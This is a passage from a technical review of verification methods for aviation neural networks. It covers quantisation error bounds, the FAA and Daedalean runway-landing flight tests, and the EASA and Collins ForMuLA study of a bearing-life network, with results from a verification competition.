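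Pointwise equality preserves every property, including robustness, but Cima and colleagues call it "likely unreachable". Pointwise closeness preserves robustness with a wider tolerance. Suppose that f moves by at most ε for every x′ within the perturbation budget of x, and that q differs from f by at most η everywhere in that region. Then

|q(x′) − q(x)| ≤ |q(x′) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − q(x)| ≤ η + ε + η = ε + 2η.

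If the trained model's estimates of a runway corner at x and x′ differ by at most 2 pixels, and conversion shifts each estimate by at most 0.5 pixels, the converted model's estimates differ by at most 3 pixels. The tolerance η counts twice because conversion may shift the two estimates in opposite directions.

The accuracy bound includes η only once. If the trained model's error on the unaltered image is e, the converted model's error on any altered version is at most e + ε + η, provided the true position has not moved. In the earlier landing calculation, the geometry allowed an error of 0.53 pixels, and the network's ordinary error was 0.4. A conversion error of 0.05 pixels would cut the remaining allowance for noise from 0.13 to 0.08.

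The next table applies the ε + 2η rule to the two-input network, with h₁ and h₂ again stored over the range 0 to 0.75. Each can be off by up to half a step, so η is at most one full step. The proved movement before conversion is ε = 0.2, and the requirement is 0.25.

| Bits | Step size, and limit on η | ε + 2η | Does the rule prove the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | No |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | No |
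| 6 | 0.012 | 0.224 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.206 | Yes |

A "no" from the rule does not settle whether the requirement holds. At 2 bits the requirement is false, as the calculation above showed. At 4 bits it is true, because the quantised output still moves by at most 0.2, but the rule is too coarse to prove it.

For outputs that are categories, such as the traffic detector's aircraft types, the equivalent condition is that one category's score exceeds every other by more than 2η throughout the region. That category then still has the highest score if every score changes by at most η.

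A small average difference between the trained and converted models gives no such result. Suppose the two models match exactly, except on one image in 100,000, where the converted model misplaces a corner by 100 pixels. The average difference is only 0.001 pixels, so the average error can grow by no more than that. But if one of the bad images lies within the perturbation budget of x, a change of 2 grey levels can move the corner by about 100 pixels. A smaller average difference does not rule this out, because the images within 2 grey levels of x are too small a share of all possible images to affect the average much.

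### Proving a bound on the conversion error

The ε + 2η rule is useful only if someone can prove a value for η, and Zhang and colleagues built their tool to do this. The tool takes a network, its quantised version and a region of inputs, and checks whether the two networks' outputs always differ by less than a stated bound in that region. It first tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer. If that is inconclusive, it passes an exact version of the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which makes the method sound and complete.

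Tracking the difference directly gives much tighter bounds than analysing the networks separately. In the 2-bit example, y lies in [−0.3, 0.1] before quantisation and in [−0.5, 0.25] afterwards. Subtracting one range from the other gives a bound of 0.6 on the difference, although the two networks never differ by more than 0.25 on the same input.

Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on ACAS Xu networks and on classifiers of handwritten digits, with 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits. These are far smaller than the networks in an aircraft's camera system. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing 12-megapixel images at 6 frames a second can have around 100 million parameters. For classifiers, the tool bounds only the predicted category's score, but proving that the category stays the same also requires bounds on the rival scores.

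Pruning followed by retraining changes weights throughout the network, so it needs a similar comparison between the original and retrained networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form of equivalence that takes confidence into account and can cover large parts of the input space, whereas earlier guarantees held only near chosen inputs. Such a guarantee would suit aviation better, because a bound on η near one test image applies only to the proof at that image.

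### Repeating the evidence on the aircraft's computer

Cima and colleagues doubt that developers can always prove a strong enough link between the two models, and suggest measuring the inference model's performance directly on the aircraft's computer. This works for generalisation bounds, including the VC bound, because they depend on the measured error, the amount of data and the class of possible networks, not on how the developers arrived at the network. If the converted model is wrong on 2% of 10,000 independent test images, the earlier test-set formula limits its error rate on new images to about 3.5%, with 99% confidence. This holds only if the developers did not use those images to choose the quantisation ranges.

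The 2021 study mentions one drawback of evaluating the network on the aircraft's computer, which isn't built to process large data sets. At 30 images a second, a million images would take about nine hours, which seems manageable. The study also points out that a complexity-based bound has to apply to the class of pruned or quantised networks, and researchers may not have derived one for that class.

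Cima and colleagues add that "similar considerations would apply to other properties". For robustness, this means repeating the proof, because running images through the computer cannot replace it. A crop of 128 × 128 colour pixels has 49,152 values. If each can change by up to 2 grey levels in either direction, it has five possible settings, which makes more than 10 to the power 34,355 images around a single photograph. The developers would have to give a verification tool an exact description of the converted network, including its rounding and cut-offs, and show separately that the aircraft's computer implements that description.

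Repeating the proof on a quantised network may be harder than the original proof. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. It also describes techniques that made solvers several orders of magnitude faster on robustness problems. Full quantisation helps verification in one way, because integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a number overflows.

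Teams can avoid some of the duplication by changing the order of work. Cima and colleagues recommend doing any quantisation or pruning that requires further training during the original training phase. A team that did this could run its robustness proof on the smaller network and would then need to account only for the later steps, such as compilation. Whether the compiler needs formal qualification depends on how thoroughly the team checks its output.

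They also say that smaller models tend to suit formal verification better. This is plausible, but the gain depends on what pruning removes. Deleting whole units can remove undecided ReLUs, and removing ten of these cuts the maximum number of cases by a factor of 1,024. Deleting scattered weights may leave every ReLU in place, but it leaves fewer terms in the network's sums, which usually narrows the ranges that a tool has to consider.

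### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The statistical guarantees hold only for images like those the developers planned for, so out-of-distribution detection, which recognizes unfamiliar inputs during flight, is central to CoDANN II. Cima and colleagues describe three kinds of check. The system can compare flight conditions such as altitude and time of day with their permitted ranges. It can measure brightness, contrast and texture, over the whole image or part by part. It can also compress each image into a short list of numbers, for example with a second neural network, and test whether those numbers are typical. An image that fails this last test is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar image may pass because compression discards information. Cima and colleagues therefore ask developers to estimate how many unfamiliar images would pass.

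These checks offer little protection against inputs that no robustness proof covers. Almost every new camera image lies outside the small boxes that a tool has analysed, even if it shows a familiar scene in good light. A monitor that accepted only images inside the boxes would reject nearly everything, and one that accepts familiar images lets through many that no proof covers.

Cima and colleagues come closest to discussing local robustness in a passage on tracking. They suggest that errors a one-pixel change might correct would be independent from frame to frame, and filtering handles independent errors well. But they do not measure how common these errors are, or whether quantisation makes them more frequent. They are more concerned about regions with little training data.

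## The FAA's 2021 flight tests of the same landing system

The FAA and Daedalean studied the landing system together from September 2020 to September 2021. They followed the W-shaped process and flew a prototype in Florida on 31 March 2021. The report by Balduzzi and colleagues is dated November 2021, and the FAA released it in May 2022. The researchers did not formally verify the networks, but they measured how long the network's errors last across frames, which Cima and colleagues had only discussed.

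### The test flights

Daedalean mounted a 12.3-megapixel camera under the right wing of an experimental Cessna 182. The camera took six pictures a second, and an onboard computer ran the networks on a graphics processor. A pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew the aircraft, with two FAA staff invited to observe.

The prototype flew without out-of-distribution detection, which Daedalean had not finished, and its computer could run the network that finds the runway only once every 1.4 seconds. Daedalean did not quantise or prune the networks, but a compiler converted them for the graphics processor.

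The two flights used five runways at three airports:

| Runway | Size | Approaches in the training data | Approaches flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 975 × 23 m | 25 | 4 |
| Sebastian 23 | 1,226 × 23 m | 2 | 7 |
| Melbourne 9L | 1,829 × 46 m | 4 | 2 |
| Vero Beach 12L | 1,068 × 23 m | 0 | 4 |
| Vero Beach 12R | 2,229 × 32 m | 0 | 3 |

These add up to 20 approaches, but the report's summary gives 18, probably because it leaves out the final landing of each flight. The appendix also plots 20 but assigns them to flights and runways differently, so a reader cannot always match a failure to a runway.

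Balduzzi and colleagues compared the system's guidance with GPS, their best available reference, which they assumed was accurate to 10 m. On the first approach, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track for most of the descent. The system measures its vertical angle from a point 1,000 m beyond the start of the runway, so an error of 0.3° is about 24 m of height at 1.9 nautical miles and 8 m at 0.3 nautical miles, where the evaluation ended. GPS was too coarse to confirm the 3 m accuracy assumed in the earlier landing calculation. Balduzzi and colleagues give no average or maximum position error for the flights.

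### What went wrong in flight

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. When the pilot turned sharply on purpose, the prototype lost the runway for a few seconds because the detection network did not run often enough. On two of the four approaches to Vero Beach 12L, several runways were in view and the system failed to settle on the right one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river whose two bridges resembled the ends of a runway.

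The second flight took off shortly before sunset. The system worked on the approaches to Vero Beach 12R despite severe glare. At first, guidance at Sebastian 23 began 1.4 nautical miles out, and that distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile. The system gave no guidance on the final landing, when the light was well below its permitted limits. FAA pilots reported that they could see the runway in evening conditions when the system did not detect it.

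The appendix describes more serious failures. On two approaches the prototype tracked something outside the runway, and on at least one of them it gave wrong guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues state that their later out-of-distribution detector easily recognises such cases. On other approaches, the height and distance estimates were wrong because the database had the wrong runway size. A single camera cannot distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one far away, so the software uses the stored width to set the scale. If the database listed a 32 m wide runway as 30 m wide, the height and distance estimates would be about 6% too small in every frame.

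*Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a company press release published by AVweb, quotes Daedalean's chief executive saying that the system spotted a runway it had not been trained on from almost 5 km away. The system spots a runway before it begins guidance, which started about 3.5 km out on the first approach.

### Errors on recorded images

The more detailed measurements come from recorded images in which people had marked the runway by hand. Daedalean had over 200,000 such images from 14 airports, and 30,000 synthetic ones. The network that extracts the runway's geometry outputs six numbers, including the angle between the runway's two sides and the distance in the image from the runway's near end to its vanishing point, where the sides would meet if extended.

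The next table gives errors partway through training. Its last column shows how often the distance error was smaller than the standard deviation the network predicted, which should happen about 68% of the time.

| Images not used in training | Angle error, median / 95th percentile | Distance error, median / 95th percentile | Distance error within predicted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from known approaches | 0.4° / 1.8° | 1.6 / 18.3 pixels | 76% |
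| New approach, known Florida runway | 0.4° / 1.1° | 1.8 / 12.9 pixels | 63% |
| New approach, known runway at Brno | 0.9° / 1.9° | 5.8 / 51.6 pixels | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 1.7° / 6.6° | 17.3 / 312.5 pixels | 27% |

The median distance error was about ten times as large on unseen runways as on random frames from known approaches, and the median angle error was about four times as large. The network also greatly underestimated its distance errors on unseen runways. Balduzzi and colleagues infer that it had memorised some features of the training runways, and they call for further development.

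They also call the 95th percentile the "worst case", which is much weaker than the worst case in a robustness proof. One image in 20 has a larger error, which at six images a second means one every 3.3 seconds on average.

These were validation images, which developers consult when choosing between models, so they were not a proper test set. Balduzzi and colleagues used them because the recordings Daedalean had set aside for testing were unlabeled. Daedalean had not labeled those recordings because the system was still in design.

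### Robustness, coverage and sensitivity

Balduzzi and colleagues write that a full process would also study "robustness (sensitivity to small perturbations)", but they do not specify a solver, perturbation budget or output tolerance. Proving robustness for their system would be difficult because the geometry network is an ensemble of four networks, each with about 2.25 million weights. Their "robustness tests" in flight were steep or offset approaches, sharp turns and fading light, which fits EASA's use of the word "robustness".

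During training, the developers randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of images, rotated and mirrored them, and simulated small changes of viewpoint. Balduzzi and colleagues do not give the size of these changes. The developers left the validation images unaltered, so the results do not show how much the output changes with brightness. Noise and weather appear only in the generation of synthetic images and the choice of data.

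Sample requirements state that the network must work for images with brightness between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness above 4.5. These ranges do not limit how much the network's output may differ between two similar images.

Only one experiment deliberately altered images. The developers moved a blurred square of 8 × 8 pixels across the 128 × 128 crop and recorded how the estimated position changed. The estimate was most sensitive to the runway's corners and edges and to the horizon. They also blurred either the whole runway or everything around it, and blurring the runway almost always caused the larger error. These are the saliency results that EASA's annex cites. They are good evidence that the network relies on the right part of the image, but they do not bound the effect of small changes to an image.

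To measure coverage, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of each position parameter into ten parts, giving 1,000 cells, and found images in about 700. Most of the empty cells represented dangerous situations, such as a steep approach far to one side. The data also lacked desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 m, and had too little bad weather. One image is enough to fill a cell, and the cells cover only position, not other conditions. Dividing all six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and orientation into ten parts would give a million cells, and 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth of them.

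The sensitivity analysis, which the annex also cites, assumed a runway 30 m wide. When the aircraft was within 1 km of the runway and aligned with it, the estimates of distance, altitude and descent angle were very insensitive to errors in the network's six outputs. At large distances and altitudes, the altitude estimate was sensitive to errors in the angle between the runway's sides, and the network made larger errors in that angle on unseen runways.

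### From frame errors to system failures

The safety assessment builds an argument from the errors in single images to the behaviour of the whole system:

1. Balduzzi and colleagues classify the possible failures. Wrong guidance that the crew receives without a warning is "Major" if the system only advises the pilot, because the pilot can still see the runway. If the system steers the aircraft and nothing else checks it, the same failure is "Catastrophic".
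2. They check how well the data covers the operating conditions, since any guarantee about new images depends on that.
3. They model the geometry network's errors as following a normal distribution, and use validation results to bound its mean and spread.
4. They use a monitor to reject unfamiliar images. Their chosen setting kept 96.4% of the genuine runway images in their evaluation.
5. They convert errors in the network's six outputs into errors in position.
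6. They simulate approaches, add random errors to the true values in every frame, and pass the results through the filter. Without a filter, the position estimates were noisy. With the filter used in the landing system, no large outliers remained.
7. They calculate how often the runway tracker would miss a runway, lose one or lock onto something false.

Step 3 is optimistic. Balduzzi and colleagues bound the average error, measured in units of the network's own predicted standard deviation, to within about 0.03 by assuming a million test images. Their six validation sets held about 2,000 each, and with 12,000 images the same formula gives a margin of about 0.26. They also left out one runway whose errors were clearly biased. The normal distribution fits worst at the extremes, which matter most for rare failures.

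Step 6 covers two simulated approaches, with 20 runs each. Balduzzi and colleagues say a complete analysis would use a very large number. They do not combine the steps into a failure rate for the system, and their diagrams of how faults combine contain no probabilities.

### Dependence between frames

In steps 6 and 7, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that errors in different frames are independent. Suppose each frame has a 1% chance of error and the system fails only if ten frames in a row are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If one wrong frame means all ten are wrong, the chance is 10⁻².

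Even a little dependence between errors in different frames removes most of the benefit. If the error rate per frame is 0.01 and 1% of the errors come from a cause that lasts through all ten frames, the chance of failure is at least 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. Halving the error rate per frame would then halve the chance of failure, rather than cut it about a thousandfold, as it would if the errors were independent.

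Balduzzi and colleagues estimated how much time must pass before two of the geometry network's errors are effectively unrelated. Averaged over the training approaches, it was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the output, or about 16 to 21 frames. On one validation approach it reached 6 seconds for one output. The errors as a whole are therefore not independent between frames, though some may be. Cima and colleagues had suggested that errors a one-pixel change might correct would be independent. The nine-frame median in the earlier example would cover only 1.5 seconds at this frame rate, so all nine positions could share one error.

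Correlation between misses in successive frames can greatly change the estimated chance that the tracker loses the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues assume a 10% chance of missing the runway in each frame and a tracker that gives up after ten consecutive misses. They find that the chance of losing the runway at least once in five minutes is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. If the overall miss rate stays at 10% but a miss follows a miss with probability q, the expected number of losses in 1,800 frames is 1,800 × 0.1 × (1 − q) × q⁹.

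| Chance q that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Expected losses in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.18 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 7 |

The measured dependence concerns errors in runway geometry, not missed detections, so it does not determine q. But ten frames last only 1.7 seconds, and a cause such as glare can easily last that long. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete assessment would have to include the dependence or use filters designed for it.

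A mark on the lens or the runway could cause errors that are almost fully dependent from one frame to the next. On a steady approach, the runway's near end stays in almost the same part of the camera's view, so a smear on the lens can cover it for many seconds. A mark on the runway may persist even longer in the network's input. The software cuts out an area three times the size of the box around the runway and rescales it to 128 × 128 pixels, so a patch of dark rubber near the threshold keeps roughly the same place and size in the crop as the aircraft descends. If the patch causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. Averaging the four networks may not help, because they share a design and training data and differ mainly in their random starting weights.

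Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish random from persistent causes of false runways. Random false detections rarely line up, and a formula in their paper shows that the chance of their doing so falls rapidly with the number of frames required. The formula does not apply to persistent false detections, which come from real objects that resemble runways. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the W-shaped process to eliminate these through better data. All the false runways in the flight tests were persistent.

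### Flight tests compared with robustness proofs

The flights tested the camera, database, computer, tracker and filter together, in real light and over real terrain. The failures seen in flight came from an incorrect runway size, confusing surroundings, a slow computer and poor light. A proof that the geometry network tolerates changes of 2 grey levels would not have prevented any of them.

Twenty approaches are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even with no failures, they would show with 99% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about 21% of similar approaches. They also cannot rule out a failure caused by a rare pattern of tiny pixel changes. If each approach lasted about 90 seconds, the flights produced around 10,800 frames, while a proof at a single crop covers every image within its perturbation budget.

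Flight recordings could make such proofs more useful. An engineer could take consecutive crops from one approach and try to prove local robustness at each. The filter would have a good chance of removing the errors if the tool found counterexamples only at scattered frames, but a small, lasting disturbance might get through if it found them at dozens of frames in a row.

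## The 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace report on formal methods

In April 2023, EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). It is the one EASA study devoted to formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes formal verification. Its worked example is a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing on an aircraft, and does not involve cameras or landing.

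According to EASA, the partners aimed to survey the available techniques and their limits, find efficient ways to apply them to the stability and robustness of trained networks, and identify some as means of compliance, which are methods that a regulator accepts as evidence. According to EASA's project summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, they used formal methods and supporting statistics on the bearing network to check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

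The summary contains no proof counts or run times, but Collins also submitted the bearing problem to the 2022 international competition for verification tools, and the organisers published detailed results. The figures below for network size, input changes and proofs come from that competition, whose networks may differ from the one in ForMuLA.

### The bearing network

The remaining useful life of a part is how long it can run before it needs repair or replacement. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces Collins's description of the problem of estimating it. A good estimate lets an airline service a part when it wears out instead of at fixed intervals. In ForMuLA, maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, but Collins notes that pilots could also receive estimates in flight.

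The network's input is a window of sensor measurements from recent time steps. Convolutional layers slide small filters across the window to pick out patterns, and fully connected layers combine these into a single number, the remaining life. All the activation functions are ReLUs. The competition used three such networks, with about 5,500 to 28,000 neurons, trained on the same data about parts that degrade during flight.

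Even the smallest of these networks has 18 times as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network, but their inputs make formal verification manageable. Between 2 and 200 input values vary in any one property, compared with 49,152 in the landing system's 128 × 128 crop. Each value is also a physical measurement, so an engineer can take a perturbation budget from the sensor's specification and say which way the estimate should move as the bearing wears, which nobody can do for a single pixel of a runway image.

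### Three kinds of property

Write x for the window of measurements, as a list of numbers, and f(x) for the estimated remaining life. The competition's robustness property lets a chosen set S of the inputs vary and holds the others fixed:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every i in S, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all other i, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

This is local robustness as defined earlier, restricted to a few inputs, and EASA would call it stability. The set S contains 2 to 16 inputs, and δ ranges from 5% to 40%. Müller and colleagues do not say whether δ is a percentage of the reading or of its normal range, and they give no value for ε. A script picks the points x at random from a test data set. The range of δ gives the tools problems of varying difficulty, and its upper end is probably far beyond the noise of a working sensor.

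A monotonicity property concerns the direction of the change. As a bearing wears, some measurements, such as vibration, tend to rise, and the estimated life should then fall. In a simple form, the property is

f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever x′ is x with a wear-related measurement shifted upwards.

The competition used shifts of between 5% and 20% from a given point.

The remaining kind, which Collins calls "if-then", is not tied to a test point. It fixes a range for every input and a range for the answer:

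if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d.

For example, the estimated life should be short whenever all the vibration readings are high. Collins supplied several such properties, with input ranges of different widths.

Verification tools can handle all three kinds because each reduces to linear conditions. At a fixed test point, f(x) is a known number, so "the estimate moves by at most ε" becomes two inequalities on the output, and monotonicity becomes one.

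A network can satisfy the tolerance and still get the direction wrong. Suppose a network estimates the remaining hours from one vibration reading v as

y = 100 − 30·ReLU(v − 1) + 50·ReLU(v − 2).

At v = 1.9 the estimate is 73 hours. If v rises by 10%, the estimate falls to 71.8 hours, as it should. If v rises by 20%, the estimate is 75.6 hours, so the network predicts a longer life for a more worn bearing. For all shifts up to 20%, the estimate stays between 70 and 75.6 hours. The network therefore passes a stability check with ε = 5 hours but fails the monotonicity check. This failure matters to a maintenance engineer because it suggests that the network has learned something false about wear.

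### From test points to the whole domain

Ideally, these properties would hold throughout the operational design domain. Proving stability over the whole domain means comparing f(x) and f(x′) when neither input is fixed, so a tool has to analyse two copies of the network at once, with twice as many inputs and ReLUs.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replace each global property with local ones, defined at the points of the test data set. This makes the problem manageable for existing tools but leaves gaps between the points. The Collins researchers acknowledge that they still need to collect evidence that this substitution works and derive bounds on its error.

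The gaps between proved regions grow quickly with the number of inputs. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and a proof at a test point covers changes of ±0.05, covering the whole domain takes 100 well-placed proofs with two inputs and 10¹⁶ with 16. Real sensor data occupies only a small part of that space, so the proofs may cover much of what matters, though this has to be shown. An if-then property covers a wide region in one proof, but the bounds are looser and more ReLUs remain undecided.

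Kirov and colleagues combine abstract interpretation with simulation-based falsification to settle more properties. Abstract interpretation, which includes methods such as interval propagation, can prove a property but not disprove it. Simulation-based falsification runs the network on many inputs in search of a counterexample, so it can only disprove a property. If neither method succeeds, the property remains undecided.

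### Results in the 2022 competition

Six tools produced results on the bearing benchmark. The organisers credited them as follows:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 16 | 45 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 15 | 45 | 1 |
| VeriNet | 16 | 43 | 0 |
| PeregriNN | 14 | 42 | 0 |
| CGDTest | 1 | 42 | 15 |

The winner on this benchmark, nnenum, encloses the network's possible outputs in geometric shapes, first coarse, then more precise. If the shapes are still too coarse, it splits ReLUs into their active and inactive cases and works on many cases in parallel. MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN combine linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and MN-BaB adds constraints that link several neurons. VeriNet also uses linear bounds and branching, and it searches for counterexamples with a gradient-based method. PeregriNN solves a linear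 program and uses the solution to choose which ReLU to split next.

Run times were short. The organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time, counted any time under one second as one second, and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. Each of the top three tools was fastest or tied for fastest on at least 56 properties. The three tools must have tied on most of these properties, probably because they all finished within a second. The hardware cost about three dollars an hour to rent, and nnenum did not need a graphics processor.

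Unlike the other tools, CGDTest only searches for counterexamples, using gradient descent, and treats an unsuccessful search as proof that the property holds. It gave 15 wrong answers on this benchmark. Müller and colleagues observe that, across the competition, it often reported a property as true when other tools had found a counterexample. On one bearing property, CGDTest returned "true" and α,β-CROWN returned "violated". α,β-CROWN was right, but it lost 100 points because it had not saved its counterexample to disk.

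About three-quarters of the properties that nnenum settled were false. This proportion does not measure how often the bearing networks fail in service, because changes of up to 40% are severe, the result depends on a tolerance that Müller and colleagues do not give, and a competition needs both true and false properties to test its tools. The results show that tools can settle such questions within seconds for networks with thousands of neurons, but they are weaker evidence about whether any particular bearing network is fit for use.

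Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, made the trained networks, test data and property generator public, so anyone can repeat the analysis. The organisers have also kept the problem in later competitions. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describe the same three networks and kinds of property.

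### Counterexamples that cannot occur

A counterexample matters only if the aircraft could produce that input. Engineers often describe the permitted inputs as a box, with a minimum and maximum for each sensor taken from the training data. In the Collins talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu points out that this treats the sensors as independent, when measurements of the same physical environment often rise and fall together.

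Suppose two readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, never differ by more than 0.2. The box covering both ranges contains the point (0.9, 0.1), which no real bearing would produce, and a tool might report it as a counterexample. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. If the data fill the permitted band, the hull has an area of 0.36, compared with 1 for the box. Current tools can use a hull directly because linear inequalities describe its boundary.

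The smaller region makes proofs easier and removes impossible counterexamples, but it also makes the proofs depend more on the data. If the training set contains no bearing with a rare kind of damage, its readings may lie outside the hull, and the proof would not cover them. The box has the same weakness to a lesser extent because it is larger.

### Formal methods as evidence for EASA's objectives

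EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key objectives in its concept paper on machine learning. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation by a Collins researcher, goes a little further and describes the project as proposing formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for these objectives, with EASA's validation. The same slide lists positioning Collins as a technology leader among the project's goals, which is a reason to prefer EASA's more cautious wording. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite the project as a concrete example of formal methods in this role, and place the use of these methods in two phases of development, managing the learning process and verifying the inference model.

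Cofer's definitions help to match proofs to objectives. The last column below gives a formal statement that would suit each one.

| Concern | Question in Cofer's definition | Suitable formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Can small changes around a training point cause large changes in the output? | A tolerance on the output around that point |
| Robustness | How does the system respond near the boundary of the ODD? | An if-then property over a range at the boundary |
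| Generalisation | How does the system respond inside the ODD, between training points? | A limit on the error over a whole region |

Monotonicity falls under intended behaviour because it expresses what engineers know about wear. Collins checked data quality with statistical methods, since no proof about a network can show that its training data represent real bearings.

ForMuLA does not recommend specific methods or tools. EASA presents it as a theoretical case for the opportunities that formal methods offer. An applicant therefore cannot cite the report as approval of a particular solver. The choice of solver matters because, when six tools analysed the same networks in the competition, one was wrong 15 times. Cofer, by contrast, names tools including α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet in a list of techniques for trustworthy machine learning.

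### The limit on input size

EASA's summary of ForMuLA states that formal tools need further development before developers can use them on machine-learning applications, and calls for research on high-dimensional models. In one benchmark from the 2022 competition, tools had to prove that networks outlining cars in images of 31 × 47 pixels would still classify at least 90% of the pixels correctly if every colour value shifted by up to 1 level out of 255, or in some cases up to 3. The best tool proved 39 of the 72 properties, and no tool proved or disproved the rest. These networks had about 10 to 13 times as many neurons as the largest bearing network, so the number of inputs was not the only obstacle. But the landing system's crop has about 11 times as many colour values as the benchmark's images.

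Because of this limit, Cofer suggests that the aviation industry begin with two groups of applications. The first is functions whose failure would have only minor effects, for which ordinary testing against requirements may be enough. The second is applications of "simple" networks, which take a small number of sensor values, each with a known minimum and maximum, and explicitly not images. He argues that, with full learning assurance, such networks could support even the most critical functions. He expects that complex networks cannot yet meet the objectives, and describes perception as the area where neural networks are strongest and hardest to verify. His chart of aviation applications includes visual landing.

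Cofer does not say how many inputs a network can have and still count as simple. An ACAS Xu network, with five inputs, clearly counts as simple. A bearing network with a window of 200 values is harder to classify, because tools can analyse it around test points but cannot cover its whole input space with small boxes.

Cofer also reports that Collins used Marabou, a solver that combines abstract interpretation with exact search, to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which was unintended. Random testing might also have found this fault, but only if it had included the right encounter.

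### Proving a limit on the error

The properties in the bearing case limit how the output changes but do not directly limit its error. In November 2025, Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presented a Collins method that bounds the error itself. It applies to networks that approximate a function with a few inputs, each within known limits, and works as follows:

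1. Divide the whole input space into regions.
2. For each region, state the property that the network's error stays below a chosen threshold at every point.
3. Try to prove each property with an abstract interpretation solver.
4. Where the proof fails, sample or generate more data, split the region into smaller ones and try again.

Clavière's team used heuristics to keep the amount of new data low, and verified a network that performs an avionics function in this way.

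A region contains infinitely many points, while the correct answer is known only at the data points. The proof therefore needs some limit on how much the correct answer can vary between them. Let g be the correct function and suppose that it changes by at most L times the largest change in any input. If c is a data point at the centre of a region that extends r in each direction, then for every x in the region

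|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − g(c)| + |g(c) − g(x)| ≤ B + L·r,

where B is the solver's limit on how far the network's output can be from the known answer g(c). This is one way to complete the argument, and Clavière's abstract does not specify which one Collins used.

With L = 2, r = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.2, if the solver finds B = 0.15, the error limit is 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the proof fails. Halving the region's width in each of two inputs gives four smaller regions with r = 0.025, each with a new data point at its centre. If the solver now finds B = 0.1 in each, the limit is 0.1 + 2 × 0.025 = 0.15, and the proof succeeds. The network was accurate enough, but the first proof failed because the bounds were too loose.

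Dividing the inputs into regions of that first size, 0.1 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, gives 100 regions for two inputs, 100,000 for five, and 10²⁰⁰ for the 200 inputs of a bearing window. Splitting only where necessary saves a great deal of work, but it cannot make a problem of that size feasible.

### Average error and worst-case error

If Clavière's method succeeds everywhere, it closes the gap described earlier between statistical bounds on the average error and local proofs about the worst case, at least for the network concerned. If the error is at most 0.2 at every point, the average error is also at most 0.2, whatever conditions the aircraft meets within the input limits. This bound does not require independent test samples or carry a chance of failure.

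Statistical testing is still useful here because the average error may be only 0.02, which a proof that the error never exceeds 0.2 does not establish. The proof makes the average easier to estimate, because Hoeffding's inequality needs a known maximum for each error. With a proved maximum of 0.2 and 10,000 independent test inputs, the true average is at most 0.003 above the measured one, with 99% confidence. Without a proved maximum, the inequality cannot bound this average, since a single enormous error could outweigh the rest.

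A partial proof can also tighten a statistical bound. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) shows that the gain depends on the share of operational inputs that fall inside the verified region. In a simplified example, suppose a proof rules out errors above the threshold in a region known to contain 90% of the inputs met in service, so only the other 10% can contribute failures. Of 10,000 test inputs, about 1,000 lie outside the region, which gives a gap of 0.048 there. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.0048 for the whole network, compared with 0.015 without the proof. The paper does not resolve how to apply the theory in practice.

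By this calculation, local proofs about images barely improve the statistical bound on average performance, because almost every new camera image falls outside the boxes that a tool has analysed, which leaves the verified share close to zero. In a problem with five sensor inputs, the verified share can reach 100%.

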